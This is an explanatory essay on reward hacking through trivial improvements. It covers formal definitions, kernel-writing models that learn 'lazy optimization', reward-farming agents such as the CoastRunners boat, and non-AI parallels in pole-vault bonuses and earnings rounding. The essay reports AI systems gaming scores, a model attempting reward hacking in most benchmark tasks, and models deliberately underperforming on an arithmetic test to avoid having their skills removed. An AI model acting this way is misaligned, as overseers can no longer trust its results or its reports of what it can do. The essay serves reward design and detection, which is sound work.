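# Reward hacking through trivially small improvements

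## What counts as exploiting a reward with a trivial improvement?

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises a score without achieving what the designer meant the score to measure. One form of it relies on trivial improvements, which are gains too small for the designer to knowingly reward. This is possible when a scoring rule rewards a negligible gain as much, or nearly as much, as a large one.

In a constructed example, a company trains an AI system to speed up computer programs. Each job starts with code that takes 100 seconds to run, and the system gets a reward of 1 if its rewrite runs faster than that and 0 if it does not. A rewrite that takes 60 seconds and one that takes 99.9 seconds both earn 1. The company wanted the 60-second version, but the 99.9-second version is usually much easier to find.

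The terms used to describe such cases come from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. The agent is the system that acts, and its policy is the rule, usually a set of probabilities, that it uses to pick an action in each situation. The reward is the number that the training process assigns to behaviour and tries to raise. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Designers can seldom write down everything they want as a number, so they reward a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists user ratings as a common proxy for helpful conversation, and passing automatic tests as one for working code. If the proxy for a clean house is the amount of visible clutter, the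 robot can earn reward by hiding things in the wrong cabinets. This is reward hacking, which many researchers also call specification gaming.

### From true value to reward

Let v be the true value of a change to the designer, here the seconds saved. Let m(v) be the measurement of that value, here the saving shown on the timer, which may be slightly off. The reward is r = q(m), where q is the rule that converts the measurement into a reward. In the example, q(m) = 1 when m is above zero and q(m) = 0 otherwise.

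This q gives very different outcomes the same reward. Since q(0.1) and q(40) both equal 1, saving an extra 39.9 seconds adds nothing. But q(0) = 0, so the first tenth of a second determines the whole reward. Per second saved, the small rewrite, which nobody wanted, gets a reward of 10 and the large one gets 0.025, a ratio of 400 to 1.

A quantised reward takes only a few separate values, such as pass/fail or a star rating. A ranked reward depends only on order, so winning by a hundredth of a second earns the same reward as winning by a minute. A ranked reward also has a threshold, but its position depends on how well the competitors perform.

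Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe scoring as lossy compression, because a score discards most of the features that matter to people, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. A poor checker can therefore give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. Their Proxy Compression Hypothesis holds that compression leads to reward hacking in combination with two other forces. Training optimises strongly for high scores and drifts towards the easiest ways to get them, and evaluators and policies adapt to each other over time in ways that can preserve the score's omissions.

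A quantised reward is about the simplest example of this, with q in the role of C. The class "faster than 100 seconds" contains both easy and hard outcomes, and search tends to reach the easy ones first. The compression picture is less explicit about the edge of the class, where q gives nearly identical outcomes different rewards. Wahi (2026) also notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that compression alone does not prove that hacking must occur, because a single number can preserve the whole ordering that a task needs. For example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant has the wrong value everywhere but does no harm, because it ranks outcomes in the same order.

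Rewards can overvalue small gains in four main ways. Some give a fixed amount per success, whatever its size, so a hundred tiny successes get a hundred times the reward of one large one. Others jump at a cutoff, so the easiest way to get the higher reward is to land just above it. Some training methods, including the widely used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compare each answer with other answers to the same prompt and rescale the differences to a standard size, so a tiny gap can count as much as a wide one. Finally, an agent that keeps any change that scores better, with no minimum gain, can accumulate nearly worthless changes without any training.

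### The same problem in real code

Research on kernels, the small programs that carry out operations on graphics processors, offers a close parallel to the program optimiser. In *KernelBench*, Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave language models 250 kernel-writing tasks and scored them with fast_p, the share of tasks for which the model's kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as the reference code. They concentrated on p = 1, where a kernel 1.001 times as fast counts as much as one twice as fast, but left open the possibility of raising p as methods improved. The later *AdaExplore* (2026) uses thresholds of 1.2 for a non-trivial improvement and 2 for a significant one. These thresholds are conventions, and the designer decides which improvements count as trivial. A speed-up of 1.1 may be very valuable for code that runs all day in a data centre.

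In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write kernels and tracked two of these thresholds. The share of correct kernels at least as fast as the reference rose steadily, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast stopped rising after about 100 training steps. The model had learned to replace easy parts of the computation, such as a simple summation, and leave the slow parts unchanged. In one case, its kernel accounted for 0.014% of the total running time on the processor, compared with 86.15% in a better solution to the same problem. An earlier model, AutoTriton, showed a similar gap on the benchmark's middle level, where 30.6% of its kernels met the looser threshold and 9.2% met the stricter one.

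The training reward in this experiment was 1 for a correct kernel plus the speed-up itself, capped at 3, rather than a simple pass/fail. Most of the reward was still easy to get. A wrong kernel scored 0, a correct kernel no faster than the reference scored 1 + 1 = 2, and raising its speed to 1.2 times the reference added only 0.2. Liu and colleagues first suspected unstable training, but after they stabilised it, the speed-up ceiling stayed at roughly 1.2. The ceiling rose substantially once they changed the reward and filtered out low-impact samples, which makes the reward the more likely cause, at least for this model and benchmark.

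They call the behaviour "lazy optimization" and treat it as separate from reward hacking. *Kevin* (2025), which concerns another model trained to write kernels, classifies much the same behaviour as reward hacking. That model merged only simple operations and left the convolution, the operation worth optimising, untouched. Which label is right depends on the definition of reward hacking.

### Does a trivial improvement meet the formal definition?

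Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the true reward that a policy π collects on average and J₂(π) for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there exist policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

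Suppose first that the program optimiser has three options whose results are certain: leave the code alone, save 0.1 seconds, or save 40 seconds. The small rewrite has both a higher reward and a higher true value than no change. The small and large rewrites earn the same reward but differ in true value, and Skalse and colleagues note that an unhackable pair of reward functions can contain such ties. They call such a proxy a simplification, because it gives some options of different value the same reward but never ranks a worse option above a better one. On this reading, the pass/fail reward is safe, and a trivial improvement does not qualify as hacking.

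That changes once results are uncertain. Suppose the ambitious rewrite succeeds half the time and otherwise saves nothing, while the small one works 95% of the time.

| Policy | Average seconds saved | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the code alone | 0 | 0 |
| Small, safe rewrite | 0.095 | 0.95 |
| Ambitious rewrite | 20 | 0.5 |

Moving from the ambitious rewrite to the small one now nearly doubles the reward but loses almost all of the saving, so it is a reversal as defined. Skalse and colleagues give a similar example, in which the true reward is a smooth bell curve over locations and the proxy is a step function that looks like a rounded version of it. An agent between two locations can stay put or move to one of them at random. Moving at random has a higher average true reward than staying put, but a lower average proxy reward.

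Their first theorem generalises this point. If the available policies include an open set, roughly a region in which every probability can shift a little in any direction, then two unhackable rewards must either rank all policies identically or include one that is constant. The set of all policies that give every action some chance is open in this sense, so a quantised reward that discards real distinctions will be hackable there. The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies. For those, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, except in the degenerate case where the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found this exception to the original statement.

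A change in true values, like chance, can turn a harmless simplification into a hackable proxy. In another example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen with true values of 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 per room. The proxy causes no problem with these values. But if the kitchen's value rises to 3, the proxy gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) than for cleaning the kitchen alone (1), although the kitchen is worth more (3 against 2.5). The effort of reviewing changes can have the same effect. If a reviewer has to read every rewrite, a saving of 0.1 seconds may be worth less than no change. In that case, even the small rewrite that is sure to work raises the reward while lowering true value.

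A trivial improvement therefore usually meets the definition when it displaces something better, but often does not when it is measured against doing nothing. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and suggest an approximate version that counts a reversal only when the true values differ by more than some tolerance ε. With ε set at one second, the reversal in the table still counts, because the true values differ by nearly 20 seconds. They also warn that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that it leaves open whether the resulting policy does good or harm.

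Other definitions classify the case differently. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts behaviour as hacking only if the true reward falls below that of a reference policy, so code that runs 0.1 seconds faster than the original would not count. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) requires only that behaviour satisfy the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, which the 99.9-second program does. Wahi also says that an exploit can raise the proxy and leave task quality unchanged. In Wahi's example, a revised prompt raised the pass rate that an AI judge awarded for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at finding defects did not change. The broader definition is more practical for trivial improvements, since a designer who wants a 40-second improvement and gets 0.1 seconds has a problem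 even if nothing got worse.

### Why flat true value is still a loss

The harm is that training then fails to find better solutions. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient, the usual family of methods for training language models on rewards. In the simplest version of its setting, the quantity that sets an output's probability (its logit) grows at the rate π(y) × A(y), where π(y) is the output's current probability and A(y), its advantage, is its reward minus the current average reward.

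Suppose the program optimiser produces the small rewrite 30% of the time, the large one 0.1% of the time, and otherwise fails. Both rewrites earn 1, so the average reward is 0.301 and both have an advantage of 0.699. Under this formula, the logit of the small rewrite grows at a rate of about 0.21 and that of the large one at about 0.0007, which is 300 times slower. As the small rewrite becomes dominant, the average reward approaches 1 and the advantages shrink towards zero, so learning gradually stops while the large rewrite is still rare.

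A finer reward does not always fix this. Shang and colleagues prove that an output with a mediocre reward can attract probability and hold training near it for an arbitrarily long time, even though a better output earns a higher reward. The proof assumes a simplified policy, exact gradients and a single prompt. It shows that such stalling is possible, but experiments are needed to measure how often it happens in real training runs.

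### Worthless gains, noise and tampering

A reward curve can rise for several reasons. The true improvement v may be positive but so tiny that it is worthless, in which case the timer is right and the scoring rule q gives too much reward. Or v may be zero while the measured improvement m is above zero by luck, since the same code timed twice rarely gives the same number. Both count as exploiting a reward with a trivial improvement, because the scoring rule gives full reward for something the designer would not value.

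Tampering is a separate behavior in which the agent corrupts the process that produces the score, for instance by rewriting the tests or overwriting the recorded time. Krakovna and colleagues treat it as a separate challenge, and Wang and colleagues give it its own level in their classification, while Skalse and colleagues regard it as a special case of reward hacking with a somewhat imprecise boundary. Recent reports are mostly about cheating on tests and scorers. Rogero cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark.

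Protecting the scorer is the natural fix for that kind of cheating, but it does little about trivial improvements. The kernel experiments had both problems. Some generated kernels never ran, which made the code look faster than it was, so Liu and colleagues added a check that marked such code as incorrect. The plateau at 1.2 times the reference speed appeared with that check on.

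## Why does a fixed payment for each success invite many small ones?

Rules that reward small gains too heavily are older than AI training, and the men's pole vault is among the best-documented examples. In February 2020 the Swedish vaulter Armand Duplantis cleared 6.17 m, one centimetre above the world record that Renaud Lavillenie of France had held since 2014. He then broke his own record repeatedly, reaching 6.30 m in September 2025 and 6.31 m on 12 March 2026. He chose the smallest permitted increase, one centimetre, for all 15 of his records, according to NBC Sports in *Mondo Duplantis breaks pole vault world record for 15th time*. World Athletics, the governing body, approved the latest mark in July (*Ratified*, 2026). It still stood on 10 October 2026, when the Turkish newspaper Sabah listed all 15 records in *Her seferinde 1 santim daha yükseğe* (2026).

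### What a centimetre is worth

For the 2025 World Championships in Tokyo, World Athletics (2025) offered $100,000 for a world record and nothing for equalling one. A gold medal paid $70,000, so a single centimetre could be worth more than the title. Other meetings set their own terms. Older regulations from the IAAF, as World Athletics was then called, required a bonus of at least $50,000 for a record in the Diamond League, the main annual series of athletics meetings. Robinson (2024), in *$50,000 per cm*, reports that one narrow failure before the Paris Olympics cost Duplantis $50,000.

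Duplantis's world-record bonus varies with each meeting's prize money, according to BBC Sport's *How much does Duplantis get for breaking world record?* (2025), and his sponsor Puma reportedly pays extra on terms it would not disclose. Some meetings may offer no record bonus. The British Olympic medallist Holly Bradshaw told the BBC that she infers this from the times Duplantis has cleared 6.10 m and then stopped.

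How a record is measured matters as much as the payment. Long jump officials measure the jump itself, but Robinson explains that a pole vault record is the height of the bar, no matter how far above it the athlete passes. A vaulter who clears a 6.25 m bar by 5 cm gets a record of 6.25 m and can still use the extra 5 cm to set later records.

Let V be the total height an athlete could add to the record, s the smallest increase that counts, and b the bonus per record. One leap through the whole range earns b. Climbing in the smallest steps earns

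b × V/s,

with V/s rounded down to a whole number. Duplantis's 15 records cover 15 cm. At $50,000 each they would bring in $750,000, against $50,000 for going from 6.16 m to 6.31 m in one leap. (His actual income from them is unknown.) The ratio between the two totals is V/s and does not depend on b, so a larger bonus does nothing to make the leap relatively more attractive. If the rules had no smallest step, the number of payments would have no upper limit, which is one reason for contests to set a minimum margin.

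Each extra record also requires training and travel, and risks injury. If this costs the athlete the equivalent of c in money, and the fixed payment is b, each extra record brings a net gain of b − c. As long as c is less than b, the athlete gains most by breaking the record each time by the smallest margin the rules allow. Medium-sized improvements can be the best choice only if larger ones bring some reward of their own.

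### Easy targets and withheld progress

One-centimetre steps have two possible explanations. The simpler one is that the lowest height that earns the payment is also the easiest to clear. Suppose a vaulter has a 50% chance of clearing the record by 1 cm and a 20% chance of clearing it by 5 cm. If either height pays $50,000, the lower bar is worth $25,000 on average and the higher one $10,000. A vaulter who cared only about that evening's pay would choose the lower bar.

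The other explanation is that the athlete could clear a greater height tonight but holds some progress back to earn more bonuses later. This makes sense only under certain conditions, one of which is that he values future bonuses. If he values each bonus at 90% of the one before it, 15 successive records starting tonight are worth about 7.9 immediate bonuses to him, compared with one if he ignores the future.

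He also needs to be safe from rivals, because a competitor who raises the record by 5 cm takes away five chances to break it by 1 cm. Duplantis has faced little risk of this. He won in Tokyo by 30 cm (World Athletics, *Duplantis breaks world pole vault record with 6.30m in Tokyo*, 2025). In Lausanne in August 2026, his closest rival, Emmanouil Karalis, cleared 6.16 m, which was the world record before Duplantis first broke it (Associated Press, *Mondo Duplantis relishes win at lakeside pole vault event*, 2026).

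Finally, each attempt has to take little effort, and here the evidence gives less support to the idea that Duplantis could already jump much higher than his records. *Неуспешните опити*, on the Bulgarian site Sportal.bg, repeats counts from an Instagram account that follows the sport. By those counts, Duplantis failed 50 times at 6.19 m before clearing it, 17 times at 6.25 m and 15 times at 6.23 m. He had no failures at 6.18 m, which he cleared a week after his first record, so he probably had some height in reserve then. By October 2026 he had failed 18 times at 6.32 m. He took two years to get from 6.18 m to 6.19 m, so it is very unlikely that he could have jumped 6.31 m in 2020.

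Duplantis's choice of heights closely follows the payments. In Uppsala he cleared 6.08 m, asked for the bar to be raised 23 cm to a record 6.31 m, cleared it at once and finished for the evening, according to SuperSport's *Duplantis clears 6.31m to set 15th pole vault world record* (2026). In Budapest in September 2026 he went straight from 6.20 m to 6.32 m and failed three times. He told the Russian site Чемпионат, in *«Немного расстроился»* (2026), that he had already won, saw little point in clearing another height for its own sake, and wanted three good attempts at the record. When Robinson asked whether the bonus is on his mind, he said he would be lying if he denied it. But money isn't the only reward. He said spectators want to see a record and "don't care at all how much higher it is", so a small improvement earns the same applause as a large one.

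Sergey Bubka, who competed for the Soviet Union and then Ukraine, had done the same a generation earlier. He set 35 world records, indoors and outdoors, between 1984 and 1994. Tom Jennings, who sometimes acted as his agent in the United States, said that Bubka "learned to slice the bacon very thin", according to Sports Illustrated's *A Sky-high Milestone* (1991). Soviet sports authorities paid Bubka for each improvement, and promoters and equipment sponsors paid far more. His last record, 6.14 m, won him a $130,000 Ferrari, as The Moscow Times reported in *'Flying Ukrainian' Vaults to New World Mark*.

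Bubka did not always take the smallest step, however. In 1985 he went from 5.94 m to 6.00 m, as World Athletics' *Bubka reminisces on 'mission impossible' six-metre vault* (2025) describes. In 1991 he went from 6.08 m to 6.10 m, becoming the first man over 20 feet. Six metres and 20 feet were round numbers that brought fame of their own. These exceptions fit the incentive account rather well, since he took larger steps when a particular height was worth more than an ordinary record.

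It is much harder to say whether Bubka ever held back on purpose, because spectators cannot tell a deliberate miss from an honest one. A week before that 20-foot vault, he failed three times at the same height at the World Indoor Championships in Seville. According to the Los Angeles Times in *Bubka Goes Over the 20-Foot Mark* (1991), some observers suspected that he was waiting for a better offer, and one report said he had cleared 19 feet 8 inches by 10 inches. Jennings, who was in Seville, replied that the attempts were genuine, because a first 20-foot vault at a world championship would have been worth a great deal of money.

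### The ratchet effect

Economists have studied a related problem in factories. A manager who beats this year's production target may get a higher target next year, and so has a reason to hold back. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) works out how strong that reason is.

In his model the manager earns a bonus b for each unit produced above the target. The planners then raise the next target by a fraction λ of the excess. An extra unit today earns b, but it also lifts next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on, and each increase costs the manager some future bonus. With an interest rate r to discount those losses, the extra unit is worth only

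b × r/(r + λ).

If r is 10% and λ is 40%, this is a fifth of b, so a £10 bonus per unit gives the same incentive as a £2 bonus would if the target never moved.

The pole vault has a ratchet too, since each record becomes the next height to beat. But Duplantis keeps the credit for 6.31 m even if he never clears it again, whereas the factory has to repeat its larger output every year just to meet its new target. For records, a bonus proportional to the increase would therefore remove the gain from splitting an improvement into small steps, since fifteen steps of 1 cm would earn as much as one step of 15 cm. In Weitzman's factory the bonus is already proportional, but the manager still has a reason to hold back.

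The ratchet makes the manager produce less, whereas a flat bonus per record can delay the final height without lowering it. The delay still harms anyone who could have used the whole improvement earlier.

### Agents that earn the same reward again and again

A vaulter runs out of small improvements to make once he reaches the limit of his ability, but an agent can keep collecting a reward indefinitely if the rewarded event can be undone and repeated. Researchers met this problem, often called reward farming, in some of the earliest work on shaping rewards, which are small extra rewards that a designer adds to guide learning towards the main goal. Without them, an agent rewarded only at a distant goal may never reach it by chance, and so never learn.

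*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a soccer-playing robot trained by David Andre and Astro Teller. They added a reward for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

A small bonus can add up to more than a large prize if the robot can collect it repeatedly. Suppose a goal is worth 10 and a touch of the ball is worth 0.1. Reinforcement learning usually applies a discount factor γ, here 0.99, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. If the robot needs 50 steps to score and the game then ends, the goal is worth 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ at the start, or about 6, plus a few tenths for touches along the way. Touching the ball at every step forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. The robot therefore gets more reward by vibrating against the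 ball than by scoring, although each touch is worth a hundredth as much as a goal.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) report a similar unexpected result in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their simulated rider had to keep its balance and reach a distant target. In early experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the target but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. This earned it progress rewards on half of each circle without being penalised on the other half. Riding in a steady circle is also an easy way to keep a bicycle upright.

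The best-known later example is a boat in the video game CoastRunners, which OpenAI described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, but players score points by hitting targets along the course. A reinforcement learning agent found a lagoon where three targets reappeared after each hit. It circled there, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared, while catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way round the track. It scored on average 20% higher than human players. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that the score reflected racing performance, so anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the agent raced better than people.

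The soccer robot's touch bonus was an addition that the designers could remove or redesign. The boat's target points were the game's own score and the agent's only goal, so a remedy that works for the robot may not work for the boat.

In all three cases, as in the pole vault, the rule counts events regardless of how much each one adds. But none of the three systems was dividing a finite improvement into smaller ones, and the bicycle made no net progress after its first lap.

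### When a small prize counts as much as a large one

A training method can also give every success the same reward in a game whose designers had sensibly scored them differently. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) introduced an agent that learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. Scores differ enormously between games, and very large rewards cause very large adjustments to a neural network, which can make learning unstable. To use the same settings for every game, the researchers changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, a technique called reward clipping. They warned that it could hurt performance because the agent could no longer tell rewards of different sizes apart.

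In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, each pellet is worth 10 points. Eating a special pellet makes the ghosts edible for a short time, and eating four in a row earns 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points. The four ghosts together are worth 3,000 points, as much as 300 pellets. When each reward is clipped to 1, they are worth 4, as much as four pellets. Chasing a ghost takes time and carries some risk, so with clipped rewards it is a poor use of effort.

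*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) removes the clipping. Its method, Pop-Art, keeps a running average μ and a running scale σ of the values the network must predict. The network learns the rescaled value (value − μ)/σ, which stays in a manageable range. Whenever μ and σ change, the method adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. A ghost is still worth 160 times as much as a pellet, because the method divides both by the same scale.

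Without clipping, overall performance across the Atari games did not drop, though it improved in some games and worsened in others. In Ms. Pac-Man, according to a 2018 DeepMind post about the method, agents trained with clipped rewards ate pellets and ignored the ghosts, while agents trained with Pop-Art chased ghosts and scored higher. The mixed results in other games are a reason for caution. Clipping distorts the goal, but frequent equal rewards can be easier to learn from than rare large ones, so a designer who restores the original reward sizes may make learning harder.

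Pop-Art can only restore differences that the original score contains. It would not have helped with the CoastRunners boat, because the points were a poor measure of racing at any scale.

### Paying for the change in position

For shaping rewards there is an exact remedy, and it resembles paying vaulters by the centimetre. Ng and colleagues give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the target in metres. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

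F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Progress raises the potential and earns a reward. Losing the same ground costs the agent what it gained.

When γ = 1, later rewards count in full. Over a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, the extra rewards are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on. Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel and the total is Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) (a telescoping sum). The total depends only on where the agent starts and ends, not on the route or the number of steps. If the agent returns to its starting point, the total is zero.

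The table applies this to a bicycle riding in a 30-metre-radius circle about 1,000 metres from its target, with one point per metre.

| Payment rule | Half-lap towards target | Half-lap away | Full lap | Riding to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward progress, ignore retreat | +60 | 0 | +60 | +1,000 |
| Reward the change in potential | +60 | −60 | 0 | +1,000 |

Under the first rule, 17 laps earn more than reaching the target, while under the second, laps earn nothing. The same method repairs the soccer robot's bonus if possession of the ball has a potential of 0.1 and everything else has a potential of zero. Winning the ball then adds 0.1 to the reward, losing it subtracts 0.1, and touching it again while in possession adds nothing.

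With a discount factor γ below 1, the extra rewards, each discounted by its delay, add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) after n steps. A loop may then have a small positive or negative total. For example, with γ = 0.99, a bicycle standing still 100 metres from the target receives 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 point per step. These points give it no advantage over a bicycle that rides to the target. As n grows, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, so every policy ends up with the same total, −Φ(s₀), which is 100 points here. Riding to the target collects those points sooner, but standing still eventually adds up to the same amount. Since all policies gain equally, the extra reward cannot change which of them is best.

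Ng and colleagues proved that adding a potential-based reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that for any other shaping reward that depends on the state, the action and the next state, there is some environment and some main reward for which every policy that is optimal with the shaping reward added is suboptimal under the main reward alone. This second result describes the worst case. A plain bonus for each touch of the ball may be harmless in a particular game, but a designer who knows nothing about the game has no guarantee that it is.

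### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The potential must be a fixed, bounded function of the state, and the γ in the extra reward must be the agent's discount factor. When γ = 1, every policy must also eventually reach a final state whose potential is zero.

The final state's potential is easy to get wrong because many training runs stop after a set number of steps, wherever the agent is. If the potential there is above zero, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) acts as a bonus for finishing in that state. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this bonus can change the optimal policy and that setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode prevents this.

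The theorem also establishes only which policies are optimal, not which one a learner will find or how soon. A helpful potential can greatly speed up learning, while a misleading one can send the agent in the wrong direction for a long time before the main reward corrects it. The cancellation depends on the learner adding up the rewards unchanged, so GRPO, which rescales them within each group of answers, can break it.

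The most important limit of potential-based shaping is that it preserves whatever the main reward already favours, good or bad. Adding a potential for progress around the course to the CoastRunners score would not change the lagoon's advantage over racing. The designers would have to replace the score or bring in information from elsewhere. OpenAI suggested having people evaluate some of the agent's attempts, and learning from human demonstrations, since nearly all human players try to finish the race.

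A designer can build the main reward on the same principle by rewarding the total improvement between start and finish. This requires a measure on which improvements of every size are worth rewarding. Making the reward proportional keeps the agent from gaining by splitting one improvement into many, but it doesn't fix a noisy timer or a poor proxy.

### Has any AI system held back progress to slice it?

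No one has published a case in which an AI system found a large improvement and deliberately delivered it in small pieces to collect more rewards. The soccer robot, the bicycle and the boat are not examples of this, because each learned by trial and error to repeat an event that earned rewards, and nothing in the accounts suggests that it was saving progress for later.

The usual way of training language models gives little reason to expect such behaviour, because each attempt typically earns its own reward against a fixed standard. If the program optimiser from the earlier example always starts from the same 100-second program, a rewrite that takes 99.9 seconds today does not help it earn another reward tomorrow, so it gains nothing by withholding a larger saving.

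The incentive would arise in a different setup, where the optimiser may submit many versions during one job and earns 1 each time it beats its own best time. Going from 100 seconds to 60 in steps of 0.1 seconds would then earn 400, while going there directly would earn 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which raises the total reward per job, could find the route with many small steps by trial and error, without the system forming a plan or understanding the payment rule. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, and testing it would take fairly few resources.

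Some models can underperform on purpose. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave models an arithmetic test together with a document stating that a score above 50% would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skills. Several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deliberately gave wrong answers. They were avoiding a threat described in the document, which differs from rationing real progress over many rewards. Still, the result means that a simple inability to hold back doesn't explain the missing evidence for slicing.

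If slicing occurs, it should be easier to detect in software than it was in Seville. When an agent privately tests a 60-second version and then submits one that takes 99 seconds, both results will be in the logs, as long as private tests are logged as well as submissions.

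## What happens just above a pass mark?

Unlike a bonus for each new record, a pass mark gives its reward only once, at a fixed line, so it affects who makes an effort as well as how far they go. Suppose a result earns a reward B if it reaches the pass mark and nothing otherwise, and each unit of improvement takes effort equivalent to k units of reward. Someone d units below the line needs k × d of effort to earn B, which is worthwhile as long as d is less than B/k. If B is 100 and k is 10, everyone within 10 units below the line has a reason to reach it. People further down have no reason to improve, and neither do people already above the line, since the next unit would take 10 more in effort and earn nothing.

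When people can control their results closely, results that would have fallen just short of the pass mark end up just above it. A chart of all results then has a gap below the mark and a pile above it. Economists call the pile bunching.

### How a bunching test works

A bunching test estimates how many results would have landed near the pass mark anyway, based on the results further away. The analyst sorts the results into narrow bins, leaves out the bins close to the pass mark, and fits a smooth curve through the rest. Extending the curve across the omitted bins gives the counts expected if the pass mark had no effect. The excess is the observed count minus the expected count in the bins just above the pass mark, and the shortfall is the expected count minus the observed count in the bins just below it.

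Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 60 and the curve predicts 100 candidates at each nearby score, but the examiners find 70 at 58, 40 at 59, 170 at 60 and 120 at 61. There are 30 + 60 = 90 fewer candidates than predicted just below the pass mark and 70 + 20 = 90 more at or just above it, which suggests that about 90 candidates moved from failing to passing. Chance alone makes a count of 100 vary by about 10 (its square root), so the excess of 70 at the pass mark is seven times the usual variation.

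The test for bunching can give false positives. A badly fitted curve can make bunching appear where there is none, and people favor round numbers for reasons unrelated to any reward. The better studies therefore look for a second pattern that only the incentive would explain.

### Earnings that round up

Company accounts are an unusually clear example. Investors watch earnings per share, which is a company's profit divided by its number of shares. Companies report it to the nearest cent, so 10.4 cents becomes 10 and 10.5 becomes 11. A company with 50 million shares needs $50,000 more profit to move from 10.4 to 10.5 cents, but its reported figure rises by a full cent, as if profit had grown by $500,000.

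If companies nudge their earnings per share just enough to round up to the next cent, the digit 4 should be too rare in the tenths-of-a-cent place. Grundfest and Malenko (2009) tested this in *Quadrophobia*. They used the filings of 22,460 companies from 1980 to 2006, according to The Stanford Daily, and recovered the unrounded figures by dividing raw earnings by the number of shares. The digit 4 appeared in 8.5% of nearly 489,000 quarterly results, as Crossing Wall Street's *Wall Street Loves to Round Up* reports. An even spread would give 10%, so roughly 7,300 fours are missing. If the results were independent, chance would typically move the share by only about 0.04 percentage points, and the shortfall of 1.5 points is about 35 times that. The digits 2 and 3 were also too rare, which makes sense if some companies were willing to raise their earnings by slightly more.

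The sums were small. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Quadrophobia* (2010), the median firm would have needed an extra $31,000 in quarterly earnings to turn the four into a five, and the average was $149,000.

Losses offer a way to check the explanation without relying too heavily on the assumption that digits are evenly spread. A company that loses 10.5 cents a share reports a loss of 11, so here managers want the digit after the decimal point to be four rather than five. In the online appendix to *Quadrophobia*, that digit is four in 10.33% of loss-making quarters and five in 9.59%. Frequencies fall from one to eight, perhaps because small losses are more common than large ones. But the fall from four to five is 0.74 points, compared with 0.06 from three to four and 0.04 from five to six. Nothing about the digit four itself would make it rare in profits and common in losses.

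The appendix also looks at how firms do it. Working-capital accruals are accounting entries for money that a company expects to receive or pay soon, and they involve estimates. Across about 265,000 quarterly results, fours were rarer when these accruals were higher. Three measures of changes to the business itself, such as cutting research or maintenance, showed no such link. This is probably because managers learn the unrounded figure shortly before they announce it, when they can still revise an estimate but can hardly sell more goods. The rounding rule therefore mostly led companies to adjust their accounts, which did not make them more valuable.

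The published version, *Quadrophobia* (2022), finds that the pattern is stronger where executives' pay depends more on the share price, and especially strong where rounding up lets a firm meet analysts' forecasts. This suggests that firms do it because they benefit from the extra cent. Investors seem not to detect the practice. The same study finds that a firm's past avoidance of fours predicts later corrections to its accounts, enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and class actions. Gaining a tenth of a cent matters little in itself, but it seems to identify companies that take larger liberties elsewhere. Grundfest and Malenko had already pointed out in 2009 that the link holds even if the rounding itself comes from proper accounting.

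The pattern is weak evidence against any one company. The appendix's score flags a firm that reported no four in its last four profitable quarters, but a firm with evenly spread digits would do that 0.9⁴ of the time, or about 66%. Even over 20 quarters, 12% of innocent firms would report no four. Bunching is a property of a group of firms, so an investigator needs other evidence to tell which of them cheated.

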